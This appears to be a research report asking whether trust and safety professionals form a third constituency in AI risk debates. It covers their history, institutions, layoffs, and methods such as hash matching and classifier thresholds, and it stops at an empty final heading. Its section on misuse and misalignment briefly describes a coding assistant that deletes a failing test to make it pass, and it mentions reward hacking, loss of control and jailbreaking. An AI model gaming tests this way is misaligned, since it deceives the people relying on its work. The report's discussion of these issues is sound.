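# Trust and Safety Professionals as a Third Group in Debates about AI Risk

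## The AI ethics and AI safety camps, and what a third group would be

Trust and safety is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to abuse of an online service. Trust and safety teams write the service's rules, remove material that breaks them, investigate fraud and harassment, and report child sexual abuse. The field developed at social networks, marketplaces and game companies. Many of its professionals now work at AI companies, where they handle attempts to misuse chatbots and image generators.

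When trust and safety professionals joined the debate, two other groups were already arguing about the dangers of AI. The AI ethics camp consists of researchers and advocates who stress present injustice, such as discrimination, bad labour conditions and the power of large companies. The AI safety camp stresses catastrophic misuse of advanced AI and loss of human control over it. Trust and safety professionals may belong with one of these camps, or they may be a third constituency with its own outlook. The third constituency is a proposal to be tested, not an established category.

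### What each camp fears and what it wants done

AI ethics came out of older research on how algorithms affect society. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it gained momentum when companies and governments began using AI systems and the harms became visible. Examples in a Scientific American essay include wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. People in this camp trace such harms to social inequalities that the software copies and amplifies. They want mostly social and legal remedies, namely regulation, outside audits, transparency about data and decisions, and a say in design for the people a system affects.

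AI safety began with a different fear, that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape control and cause human extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to arguments by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers turned the worry into an engineering agenda. The problems it covered included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the job the score was meant to measure, and the supervision of systems whose work people can no longer check. The camp's remedies are therefore largely technical: methods for reading what goes on inside a model, for monitoring it, and for limiting the damage if it misbehaves. Much of the camp's moral argument has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason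 to work out how to do the most good.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) suggest that the two camps disagree because they differ on how likely uncontrollable AI is. Someone who thinks it likely will see work on biased hiring software as useful but beside the point, while someone who thinks the chance negligible will see talk of extinction as drawing money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller call the complaint about extinction talk the distraction argument. They pair it with an engineer's complaint against the ethics camp, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model.

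Bristow and colleagues also found that the camps have much in common, including support for many of the same policies. Both believe that technology companies usually do not take ethics and responsibility seriously. Trust and safety staff therefore fit awkwardly with either camp, since many of them work for those companies.

### The open letters of spring 2023

The dispute reached the newspapers with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signatories, eventually 31,810, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies would not agree, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, independent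 audits, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research.

The institute's letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, in its first footnote. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, replied that AI is already causing harm, that this harm results from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. The statement, quoted at more length in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts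 disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The institute replied that it did care about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers. This reply was harder to accept because Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, had given the institute $10 million in 2015. In Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), one of the two writers argued that rich donors close to effective altruism had set the terms of the whole discussion.

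A second statement followed on 30 May, a single sentence placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which made the statement easy to criticize. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, answered that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

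Each side, then, accepted some of the risks on the other's list. They disagreed about which risks should take priority and who had the standing to decide. The March letter mentioned propaganda, and in May Hendrycks named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. Platform teams had been dealing with all of these problems for years, but in the 2023 debate the problems were cited mainly to support arguments about other issues.

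In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In March 2026, it published a declaration against replacing people with machines and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, a position much closer to what the ethics camp had been asking for.

### How rarely the two camps write papers together

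Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or security. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one that matched both as mixed. They labeled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. Finally, they linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

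In the resulting network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. The two camps are also farther apart than they would be if the labels were assigned at random. Within five co-author steps, a safety researcher can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

The connections that do exist run through few people. Take the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher: the best-connected 1% of authors, fewer than fifty people, sit on 58.0% of those chains, and the top 5% sit on 88.1%. (In their abstract Roytburg and Miller write of 5% of "papers", but their table counts authors.)

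The separation is real, but these numbers exaggerate it. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% of authors were still on 52.9% of the chains. Most of the dependence on a few bridging authors is therefore an ordinary feature of scientific networks, where prolific authors link many of the others. Their appendix also shows that two ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be within five steps of each other (15.0%) than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher are, so part of the distance between the camps must come from the ethics community being loosely connected. And 51% of the authors with two or more papers were classified as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps.

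In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the content of 3,550 papers and found that the ethics and safety literatures had grown more alike over the years, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers more than the reverse. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same.

For trust and safety, the limits of such studies matter more than their results. Roytburg and Miller counted conference papers, and that count misses people whose work is deciding which accounts to ban or writing the rules for those decisions. The sorting scheme also had only two labels, ethics and safety, plus a remainder, so it could not reveal a third group even if one existed. "Content moderation", "hate speech" and "online harassment" were ethics keywords, while "AI misuse", "guardrails" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model out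 of its restrictions) were safety keywords. A paper on how to stop harassers from jailbreaking a chatbot would have come out as mixed.

### What trust and safety covers

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the organisations and disciplines that protect the internet from harmful activity and content. The 43 experts in the study's workshops worked on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Suppose, for example, that a man advertises flats he does not own on a rental site and collects deposits. A classifier, a model that labels content or behaviour, flags one listing because it resembles earlier frauds. A moderator compares it with the site's rules and takes it down. An investigator notices that nine other accounts use the same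 bank details and closes them. One of the nine belongs to an honest landlord, who appeals and gets the account back.

The boundaries of trust and safety are loose. The Integrity Institute's *Mapping the Ethical Dimensions of Trust & Safety Work* uses the term for financial crime and risk operations as well as content moderation. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compare trust and safety with "responsible AI", the broader effort to build fair and reliable systems, and note that many jobs in the two fields are similar. In their account, responsible AI shapes a system during design and training, while trust and safety handles operations. They also see trust and safety moving from responding to harm towards preventing it through product design, which makes this division less clear.

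### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system for a bad purpose. The rental fraudster misuses a chatbot if he has it write his listings in six languages, and the chatbot does exactly what he asks. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, whether or not any user means harm. A small example is a programming assistant that deletes a failing test when a programmer, meaning no harm, asks it to make the test pass. The remedies differ because a company can ban a fraudster, but banning the programmer would not fix the assistant.

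Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's catalogue of risks lists malicious use, where people intentionally use a system to cause harm, under ethics. It lists misalignment, where a system pursues goals other than the ones its designers had in mind, under safety. The papers they collected don't divide this neatly, though. The safety papers also deal with attackers, cyberattacks and weapons, and the ethics papers treat malicious use only briefly, mostly since 2024. Jailbreaking appears in both halves of the catalogue. It counts as misuse when the user has a bad purpose, but it succeeds only because the model fails to behave as its developers wanted.

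Some harms are neither misuse nor misalignment. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, mentions a Meta policy that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. A child chatting with such a bot is not misusing it, and a bot that follows the policy is doing what the company permitted, so the fault lies in the policy itself. Trust and safety professionals work on such policies every day, but Kelley and colleagues portray the field mainly as an ongoing contest between attackers and defenders. That description fits misuse very well. Misalignment involves no attacker, and it is much less clear what an experienced fraud investigator could contribute to addressing it.

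### Four tests for a constituency

Others have looked for groups beyond the two camps. Bristow and colleagues name about ten, including AI security professionals, regulators, the open-source community and the accelerationists who want AI built faster, but not trust and safety. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) proposes alignment research, the study of how to make AI follow human values, as a third camp. Vykhrest, a former trust and safety director who is now a fellow at the French Center for AI Safety, comes closest to this report's question. Vykhrest describes trust and safety and AI safety as adjacent communities that hold their conversations in parallel and wants them to talk to each other, but this does not yet make them parties to a debate.

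The four tests that follow are this text's own.

1. The group has a concern and a method distinct from those of both camps. Taking up a worry that AI safety researchers already have, and working on it with their tools, would not be enough.
2. It has its own institutions, such as professional bodies, conferences and training, which would carry on if both camps disappeared.
3. Its members identify with it. They use the name for themselves and regard people who do the same work at rival companies as colleagues.
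4. It has a public voice on AI risk. Statements that a company's staff make on the company's behalf do not count, however expert the staff.

The existing camps offer a rough standard for judging whether trust and safety professionals form a third group. The ethics camp has had two conferences of its own since 2018. For the safety camp, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found a community with close networks, its own jargon, online forums and prize competitions. Both camps spoke out publicly in 2023. Who belongs to each camp is less clear. Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", rejected the idea of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics as ahistorical in a post that OODA Loop republished, and Bristow and colleagues regard the two identities as partly stereotypes. It would be unfair to expect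 more unity from trust and safety professionals than the two camps have shown.

A group can also meet some of the tests and fail others. People with strong institutions and a firm sense of belonging but no public position on AI would be only a profession. A few former platform executives might write well about AI risk, but they would be commentators if they had no membership behind them.

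## Who trust and safety professionals are

### From fraud and spam to a named occupation

On early web pages and in chat rooms, site owners and administrators deleted comments and blocked trolls themselves, using whatever rules seemed right to them. Almost no technology company had a team for this work before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history in the training curriculum of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA).

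Much of the early abuse was committed for money. Marketplaces such as eBay and Amazon attracted fake listings, email attracted spam and phishing, and online advertising attracted people who faked clicks. The first systematic defences targeted abuse that spoiled a service for everybody, such as creating accounts in bulk to send spam. Defences against hate speech, harassment and extremism came later.

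Blackwell's *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) dates the phrase "trust and safety" to at least 1999 and lists eBay among its early users. Nobody knows who coined it. The Atlantic Council's *Current State of Trust and Safety* (2023) dates the term about ten years later, which is probably when it spread from marketplaces to the rest of the industry.

Many companies also set up teams partly to comply with laws such as the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which required them to have procedures for handling material that might infringe copyright. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shielded them from liability for what users posted and left them free to moderate it. In some companies, trust and safety still sits close to the legal department.

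Social networks needed rules about what people may say as well as what they may sell. Facebook released its first Community Standards in 2010, in English, French and Spanish, according to a timeline by Alice, a company that sells safety tools. Companies usually publish a short version of their standards and keep a longer internal one for the people who enforce them, and someone has to write both and keep them consistent.

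By the mid-2010s the largest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors on this work, as Citron and Waldman (2026) recount in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*. Russian interference in the 2016 US election then came to light. In September 2017 Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, announced that the company had found hundreds of fake accounts and about $100,000 of advertising bought by the Russian Internet Research Agency. The Russians had opened accounts, formed groups and bought advertisements, using Facebook's features as intended rather than hacking the company. Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn use this case in *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook, to distinguish trust and safety from information security. A thief who breaks into a database of private messages is a security problem, while a stalker who sends a threat through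 the ordinary send button is a trust and safety problem.

People doing this work at different companies had few ways to meet until 2018, when the law professor Eric Goldman convened a conference on content moderation at Santa Clara University. TSPA grew out of the conference and opened in 2020. Some practitioners preferred to call the work "integrity". Sahar Massachi, co-founder of the Integrity Institute, told All Tech Is Human (2022) that "trust and safety" made people think of moderators and policy staff, while "integrity" suggested product design and the behaviour of abusers. The older name seems to be prevailing, and Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, note that an international standard adopted it in 2025.

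### Who does what

TSPA's *About Us* estimates that more than 100,000 people worldwide work in trust and safety. Their jobs vary. In the rental fraud described earlier, the moderator and the investigator could act only after several other people had done their work. A policy writer had to define a false listing, deciding for instance whether an agent may advertise a flat before the tenant has moved out. An engineer built the classifier that flagged the listing. An operations manager decided how many moderators to put on the queue and checked that they treated similar cases the same way. TSPA also counts the people who answer police requests, build internal tools and make sure the company obeys the law.

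Child-safety specialists have less discretion than most of their colleagues. Stamos and his co-authors observe that the law imposes duties on platforms for a few abuses, including child exploitation, and that companies must write most of their other rules themselves.

Many of the people who review reported posts work for outsourcing firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs rather than for the platform, often in lower-wage countries. A typical moderator judges hundreds of items a day for low pay. Counting these workers as trust and safety professionals changes the group's size and character. Shulruff and Menking write that most trust and safety professionals are not content moderators, but they use "professionals" only for employees of technology companies. Toby Shulruff's earlier study of job postings, *Trust & Safety*, acknowledges that this definition excludes a large part of the workforce.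 TSPA puts content review first on its list of trust and safety work. A policy director in San Francisco and a contract moderator on a quota may well want different things from an AI company, so it matters which of them someone means when speaking for "trust and safety".

More is known about in-house staff. Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 current and former professionals between June 2023 and July 2024. Almost two thirds were women, nearly three quarters had at least ten years' experience, and 35 lived in North America. Among the 27 who mentioned their field of study, political science was the most common, ahead of social work or psychology, computer science and law. Five had worked in civil society and two in law enforcement or national security. The researchers recruited people at events and through other interviewees, which favours senior and well-connected people, so junior staff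 are probably underrepresented in the sample.

When asked why they do the work, these interviewees mentioned protecting users, hard problems and good colleagues. In a 2023 study that Shulruff and Menking discuss, Denyer Willis concluded instead that trust and safety staff are mainly oriented towards protecting their companies. That study drew on 64 interviews and observation of a cross-company group. The disagreement is hard to settle from the interviews alone, since people tend to give the more admirable reason for doing their job. The later study is also part of a history project of the Trust & Safety Foundation, TSPA's sibling organisation, which has an interest in the field's reputation. Both accounts may be right, since a person can take the job to protect children and still spend much of the week keeping the company out of trouble.

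### The bodies they belong to

Individuals can join TSPA if they work in trust and safety, hope to do so, or study it. It offers members training, a job board and meetings with people who do the same job elsewhere. Citron and Waldman write that the field's professional organisation, evidently TSPA, has more than two thousand members. That is about 2% of TSPA's own estimate of the workforce, so the association can hardly represent everyone who does the work.

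TSPA's main event is TrustCon, a conference it has held every year since 2022. In July 2026 TSPA counted more than 1,350 attendees from nearly 450 companies and 34 countries. Magid's *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* (2026) puts the figure at nearly 1,400. Most of the people Magid met there moderated communities, wrote or enforced policies, fought fraud or protected children, and many had turned to AI products. Attendance has levelled off. TSPA's *TrustCon 2025* (2025) reported 1,384 people in 2025, from slightly fewer companies and slightly more countries.

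The Integrity Institute also admits individuals, and it is a think tank as well. Its members come from 23 countries and have worked at more than 80 technology companies. They brief lawmakers, comment on bills, publish research on platform design and hold confidential sessions for organisations facing online abuse. Unlike TSPA, which concentrates on its members' careers and skills, the Integrity Institute tries to change policy.

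Companies can join three other bodies. One is the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, whose members are all technology firms. They have agreed on a set of good practices and on ways to assess whether a company follows them. In April 2026 the partnership's executive director, David Sullivan, was promoting its Safe Framework as a basis for common international standards, as Tews (2026) reports in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*.

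The Tech Coalition works against the sexual exploitation of children online and has 60 member companies, according to its *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026). Through its Lantern programme, members share signals of suspected abuse so that someone banned from one service cannot simply move to another. Signals shared in 2025 led to more than 350,000 actions against accounts, web addresses and content.

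The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) began in 2017 with four companies and had 39 member platforms at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). A record seven platforms joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. X (formerly Twitter), one of the founders, left. Members share a database of about 2.4 million hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let one company recognise a terrorist video another has already found.

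All Tech Is Human runs a much looser community. Its Slack workspace has more than 10,000 members in over 100 countries, according to All Tech Is Human's *Trust & Safety*, but they come from every part of what it calls responsible technology, so the figure is a poor guide to how many work in trust and safety. Stanford University has published a research journal, the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, since 2021. The journal was still publishing new papers in April 2026, and Stanford held the fourth Trust and Safety Research Conference, which is associated with the journal, in September 2025.

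Trust and safety therefore does well on the second of the four tests, which is whether a group has institutions that would carry on without the two AI camps. Companies and practitioners set these bodies up to deal with terrorism, child abuse, fraud and harassment, and those problems would remain if the argument about AI ended. It is less clear that the institutions belong to the practitioners. YouTube is a member of GIFCT and chaired its board in 2025 before handing over to Meta, but an investigator who works at YouTube is not a member. The Integrity Institute and TSPA come closest to belonging to practitioners, though even TSPA has corporate supporters, which pay for their teams' membership.

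### Whether it is a profession

Trust and safety has some of the features of professions such as medicine and law, which have licences, set qualifications, codes of ethics and a body of knowledge that every entrant must learn. Shulruff and Menking use the word "profession" throughout their paper, but they concede in a footnote that the field arguably does not qualify yet, because it requires no formal education, training or licence. They add that the line between an occupation and a profession has blurred, and that TSPA, specialist glossaries and university courses have moved trust and safety closer to being a profession.

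Employers mostly ask for experience. On All Tech Is Human's job board, 32% of trust and safety posts call for three or four years, 37% for five or six, and 32% for seven to nine. Many veterans entered the field by accident, and even founding members of a new team sometimes have no relevant background, as Blackwell points out.

A platform must meet formal requirements to join GIFCT, but the person it hires to run its counter-terrorism team faces no comparable test. To join, the platform must publicly ban terrorist activity, let users report content and appeal decisions, publish regular transparency reports, commit to human rights, and show that it is open to new technical tools and to working with civil society. GIFCT then reviews the platform's human rights record.

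Only some trust and safety professionals have agreed to a code of ethics. Everyone who joins the Integrity Institute accepts an Integrity Oath, which, according to the institute's *Code of Conduct*, binds them in their working lives as well as in their conduct as members. But the work needs no licence, so someone who had to leave the institute for breaking the oath could go on doing the same job. A trust and safety manager who refuses an improper order has mostly personal conviction to rely on, whereas a doctor can point to a duty that the employer did not write and cannot cancel.

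The field's knowledge has grown quickly, but much of it remains inside companies. TSPA has its curriculum, and a consortium that started at Stanford offers a free 13-module course. Stamos and colleagues say that dozens of universities now teach the subject. They also complain that knowledge was never properly pooled, so new companies run into problems that others first dealt with decades ago, and that the subject doesn't fit naturally into any one academic discipline.

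Academic research does not fill the gap. Knittel and Menking's *Bridging Theory & Practice* reviews 75 scholarly works on harassment and cyberbullying, drawn from an archive of 1,287 relevant to the field. Forty-five studied users or their posts. None of the 75 examined posts that a platform had already removed, the material moderators know best, and the researchers who designed new detection tools had apparently not consulted the practitioners who might use them. Studies of fraud or child protection could look different, since the review covered only two disciplines and two kinds of abuse. Part of the problem is that companies make staff sign non-disclosure agreements. Blackwell argues that most outside research has had to rely on assumptions about how the work is done.

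Trust and safety is an organised occupation that has not quite become a profession. This does not make it less plausible as a third constituency, since AI safety researchers need no licence either and are still regarded as a camp. The lack of a licence or an enforceable code matters more for independence, because it leaves people heavily dependent on their employer's goodwill.

### The layoffs since 2022

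Employers began withdrawing that goodwill in late 2022. After Elon Musk took over Twitter that October, he cut the workforce by half and the trust and safety team by nearly a third. The company also reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts. Other companies followed, and Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, said in a story carried by KTVZ that Twitter had "provided cover" by going first.

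Technology companies laid off more than 500,000 people between 2022 and 2024 (UW News, 2025). Trust and safety teams were clearly affected, but the figure covers every kind of tech worker and does not show how deeply those teams were cut. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) described rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft. In January 2025 Meta also announced that it would end third-party fact-checking, scale back automatic detection of rule-breaking posts and move its trust and safety teams from California to Texas.

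The best-known study of how the 2022–23 layoffs affected trust and safety staff is *The End of Trust and Safety?*, which Moran and colleagues at the University of Washington published in April 2025. They interviewed 20 professionals from gaming, marketplace and AI companies. In Shulruff and Menking's summary, extreme content, insecure jobs and public misunderstanding of the work had together damaged the professionals' well-being. The interviewees also described rules whose wording did not fit their cases, heavy responsibility, dependence on other teams, and the speed and volume of the work. Twenty interviews cannot show how many jobs disappeared, but they do show that distressing images are only part of the strain and that better counselling would not address much of it.

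All but two of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees still worked in the tech sector, in trust and safety or close to it. But the sample probably underrepresents people who had lost a job and left the industry, because they were much less likely to be at the events where the researchers looked for volunteers.

Others reply that the field is changing, not ending. In *Navigating the Headwinds* (2025), TSPA's Charlotte Willner wrote of dismantled teams and scattered colleagues, but also pointed out that governments around the world were making the work a legal requirement. Citron and Waldman agree that the field only appears to be collapsing, but they are not reassured. They say companies are replacing the broad effort to make services healthier with compliance, which means showing regulators that they have followed the prescribed steps. A company might publish every report the European Union's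 Digital Services Act requires and still leave its users no safer.

Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, doubts that compliance is to blame. Jackson thinks spam made with AI, fake nude images and violent hate speech have spread because company leaders stopped caring about the consequences. Public pressure and the threat of regulation had made them care before. This seems the better explanation of the cuts themselves, since Musk's began within weeks of the takeover and no new law required them. Citron and Waldman may still be right about which jobs survive, because a law can much more easily require a company to keep people who handle appeals and write transparency reports than people who argue against launching a product.

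That employee has also lost bargaining power. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg told Donald Trump, "I have a staff problem", when Facebook's employees wanted action against one of Trump's posts. Tech Policy Press recalled that many of those employees were gone two years later. Since then the Trump administration has barred some foreign workers from skilled-worker visas over what it regards as censorship, which gives staff another reason to avoid drawing attention. Citron and Waldman suggest a worker-run union, which could negotiate job security. Jackson likes the idea but thinks it would be hard to achieve while the US labour relations board is too weak to protect organisers.

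## How trust and safety defines harm and enforces rules

To meet the first of the four tests, a group must have a concern and a method of its own. Trust and safety staff seldom set theirs out as a doctrine, but their manuals, lectures and metrics have a lot in common. Staff divide harm into named types of abuse and ask how bad each type is, how common it is and who is behind it. They then act under written rules, and the person they penalise can usually appeal.

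### Abuse types, severity and prevalence

Two moderators told to remove "harmful" posts would soon disagree about which ones qualify, so companies divide harm into abuse types, each with a definition that moderators can apply. *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, by François, Olaizola Rosenblat and Soeth, lists 24 types, ranging from forced marriage to spoilers, in seven groups: violent and criminal behaviour, regulated goods and services, offensive content, user safety, abuse at scale (such as spam), deception, and rules specific to one community.

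Stamos (2026), in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, separates actors, behaviours and content. A Texan who posts a complaint about immigration breaks no rule. If a Russian agency posts the same words from an account with an invented Texan name, the content is still acceptable but the actor and the behaviour are not. The company can close the account without judging anyone's opinion on immigration. Stamos adds that with generative AI the actor may be the AI system itself. This makes the scheme harder to apply, because it is unclear what would count as a chatbot's intent or past offences.

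Staff then rank the abuse types. According to TSPA's *Implementing Safety by Design*, practitioners generally assess severity and likelihood, and common abuses such as spam tend to do little damage while the worst are usually rare. Stamos and colleagues also consider the product's own responsibility. Facebook once used a grid that compared the effect on the victim, from annoyance to death, with how far the product had made the abuse possible. Terrorists would exist without Facebook, but sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images, depends almost entirely on services like it, so it can deserve more of the company's effort than its severity alone would suggest. Stamos and colleagues prefer this kind of ranking to reacting to press criticism, though they concede that platforms commonly spend most of their time on problems in rich countries and in languages their executives speak.

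A company needs to measure an abuse's prevalence, the share of views or conversations that contain it, to know how common it is. The number of removals is not a reliable substitute. If moderators remove twice as many hateful posts this quarter as last, hatred may have doubled, the software may have improved, or the company may have widened its rule. Analysts estimate prevalence by having people label a random sample. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* describes prevalence as one of the measures closest to the real purpose of moderation, but expensive, because labelling takes skilled reviewers and uncovers few violations to act on. TSPA counts all the violations on a service, while Stamos counts only those that got past the service's defences, so two companies' prevalence figures may not be comparable.

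### From a written rule to a revised one

A ban on planning violence is hard to apply to a rap lyric, a crime novelist's notes, or a teenager who writes that she will kill her brother for eating her lunch. The public rule may be a single sentence, so moderators need more detailed internal guidance to decide such cases.

Staff can wait for users to report violations or use software to look for them. TSPA recommends looking for violations when the abuse is severe, widely unwanted and easy to define, and when the material is public, since people expect more privacy in direct messages. Waiting for reports fails when everyone involved is content with the abuse, as in a private group whose members trade drugs and will not report one another.

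A flagged item usually waits in a queue for far longer than a reviewer spends reading it. Managers estimate the error rate by having someone recheck a sample of decisions. They also measure consistency, meaning how often reviewers reach the same decision on the same item. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong if the guidance is bad.

Most penalties are mild. Moderators often just delete the item, because many people break rules without meaning to. They can also attach a warning, make a post harder to find, block one feature such as live video, suspend the account or ban its owner. Many companies count strikes, so several small offences can add up to a ban. In the most serious cases, such as a credible threat to someone's life, a company may tell the police.

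Appeals correct some of the mistakes, but TSPA warns that their results are hard to interpret. If reviewers overturn many decisions, the appeals process may be working well or the first decisions may have been careless, while if they overturn few, the decisions may be sound or users may have given up complaining. Michael Ong, writing for the Integrity Institute, compares moderators to prosecutors, who have much more discretion than the written law suggests. He adds that moderators almost never learn whether a decision was right, which makes it hard for them to improve.

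The sequence ends with a change to the rule or to the tools. Stamos and colleagues illustrate this with an invented video app, SnickSnack. During a routine quality check, a manager notices a dozen apparently unrelated accounts posting similar videos of children dancing. No single video breaks the rules. An investigator discovers that the accounts all came from one phone, gets permission to read the private messages, and finds the owner discussing meetings with the children and, in at least one case, a price. The company disables the accounts and informs the FBI and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives such reports. At the weekly case review, the managers treat the episode as a failure of their process. They decide to change the guidelines so that reviewers catch such videos sooner, and to repair the fake-account detector that missed the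 accounts.

Stamos and colleagues admit that companies often fall short of this. Outsiders sometimes have to push for the revision. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions, pressed Meta over what it tells users when it restricts a post because a government reported the post as illegal. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company then made those notices more specific.

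### Hash matching

The kind of detection that takes the least work finds only material that somebody has already identified. A trained person first confirms that an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Software turns the image into a hash, the digital fingerprint described earlier, and an organisation such as NCMEC adds the hash to a shared list. When a user uploads a picture, the service computes its hash and checks it against the list. Tools such as PhotoDNA use perceptual hashes, which barely change when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so the software can look for a close match instead of an exact one. Companies can share the list without sharing the images, and moderators don't have to view the same abuse repeatedly.

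François and colleagues point out that people can sometimes defeat audio and video hashes by altering a file's length or encoding, and that outsiders cannot easily see how an item gets onto a list. New material is a more serious problem because it has no hash on any list. For years this mattered less because offenders kept recirculating the same several hundred thousand images, by the estimate Kelley and colleagues cite. Image generators remove that advantage. In 2023 NCMEC had its first day with a million reports, nearly all because of a single viral meme, and its staff could cope only because software grouped the copies. The software could not group a million different generated images in this way.

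For new material, companies need a classifier, which gives each item a score for how likely it is to break a rule. Staff choose a threshold, and the software flags everything that scores above it. Two numbers describe the result:

- Precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms). This is the share of flags that are right.
- Recall = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + missed violations). This is the share of real violations that the classifier catches.

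Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

### Why most alarms about rare abuse are false

The following hypothetical example uses invented figures. It concerns chatbot conversations, where AI companies now apply a version of the enforcement sequence.

Suppose users hold 100 million conversations a day, and in 1,000 of them someone is planning violence. Even a classifier that catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would produce about 100,000 false flags a day and 950 correct ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

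The problem arises because the abuse is so rare. If one conversation in a hundred involved violent planning, about nine in ten of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

People then review the flags. Suppose they keep 80% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, which leaves 760 real cases and about 1,000 mistaken ones. At three minutes a flag, this takes roughly 630 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. Each person reads 160 conversations in a shift, of which one or two are real. Reviewers could easily become inattentive, so the 80% figure may well be generous. Even at 80%, they wrongly dismiss 190 real cases, nearly four times the 50 that the classifier misses.

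The company could move the threshold. The table compares the setting just described with a stricter one, which flags less, and a looser one. The reviewers are equally good in all three rows.

| Threshold | Real cases caught by classifier | False alarms | Flags that are right | Reviewers needed | Left after review: real | Left after review: mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 800 | 10,000 | 7.4% | 68 | 640 | 100 |
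| Middle (95%, 0.1%) | 950 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 631 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Loose (99%, 1%) | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 6,256 | 792 | 10,000 |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one finds 120 more real cases and adds 900 mistaken ones, or about 7.5 for each real case. Moving from middle to loose finds only 32 more real cases and adds 9,000 mistakes, about 280 for each real case, and the company has to find another 5,600 reviewers. TSPA thinks it may be worth accepting several false alarms to avoid one miss when somebody may be in imminent physical danger. That would justify the middle setting, but the loose one is much harder to defend, especially if the penalty is severe.

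Kelley and colleagues suggest that a language model could do the first reading and pass only the doubtful cases to people. Stamos notes that Meta announced a related change in March 2026, with AI systems replacing outside moderation firms. Having a model read first could remove most of the need for human reviewers, but it would prevent fewer of the mistakes if this second model misread the same crime fiction as the first.

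The company in the example would also struggle to find out how common violent planning is. If one conversation in 100,000 is a real case, a random sample of 100,000 would contain one on average and often none. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the company would need around 100 real cases, which means sampling about ten million conversations. Reading them at three minutes each would take one person 62,500 working days.

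### What Meta's figures show about the trade-off

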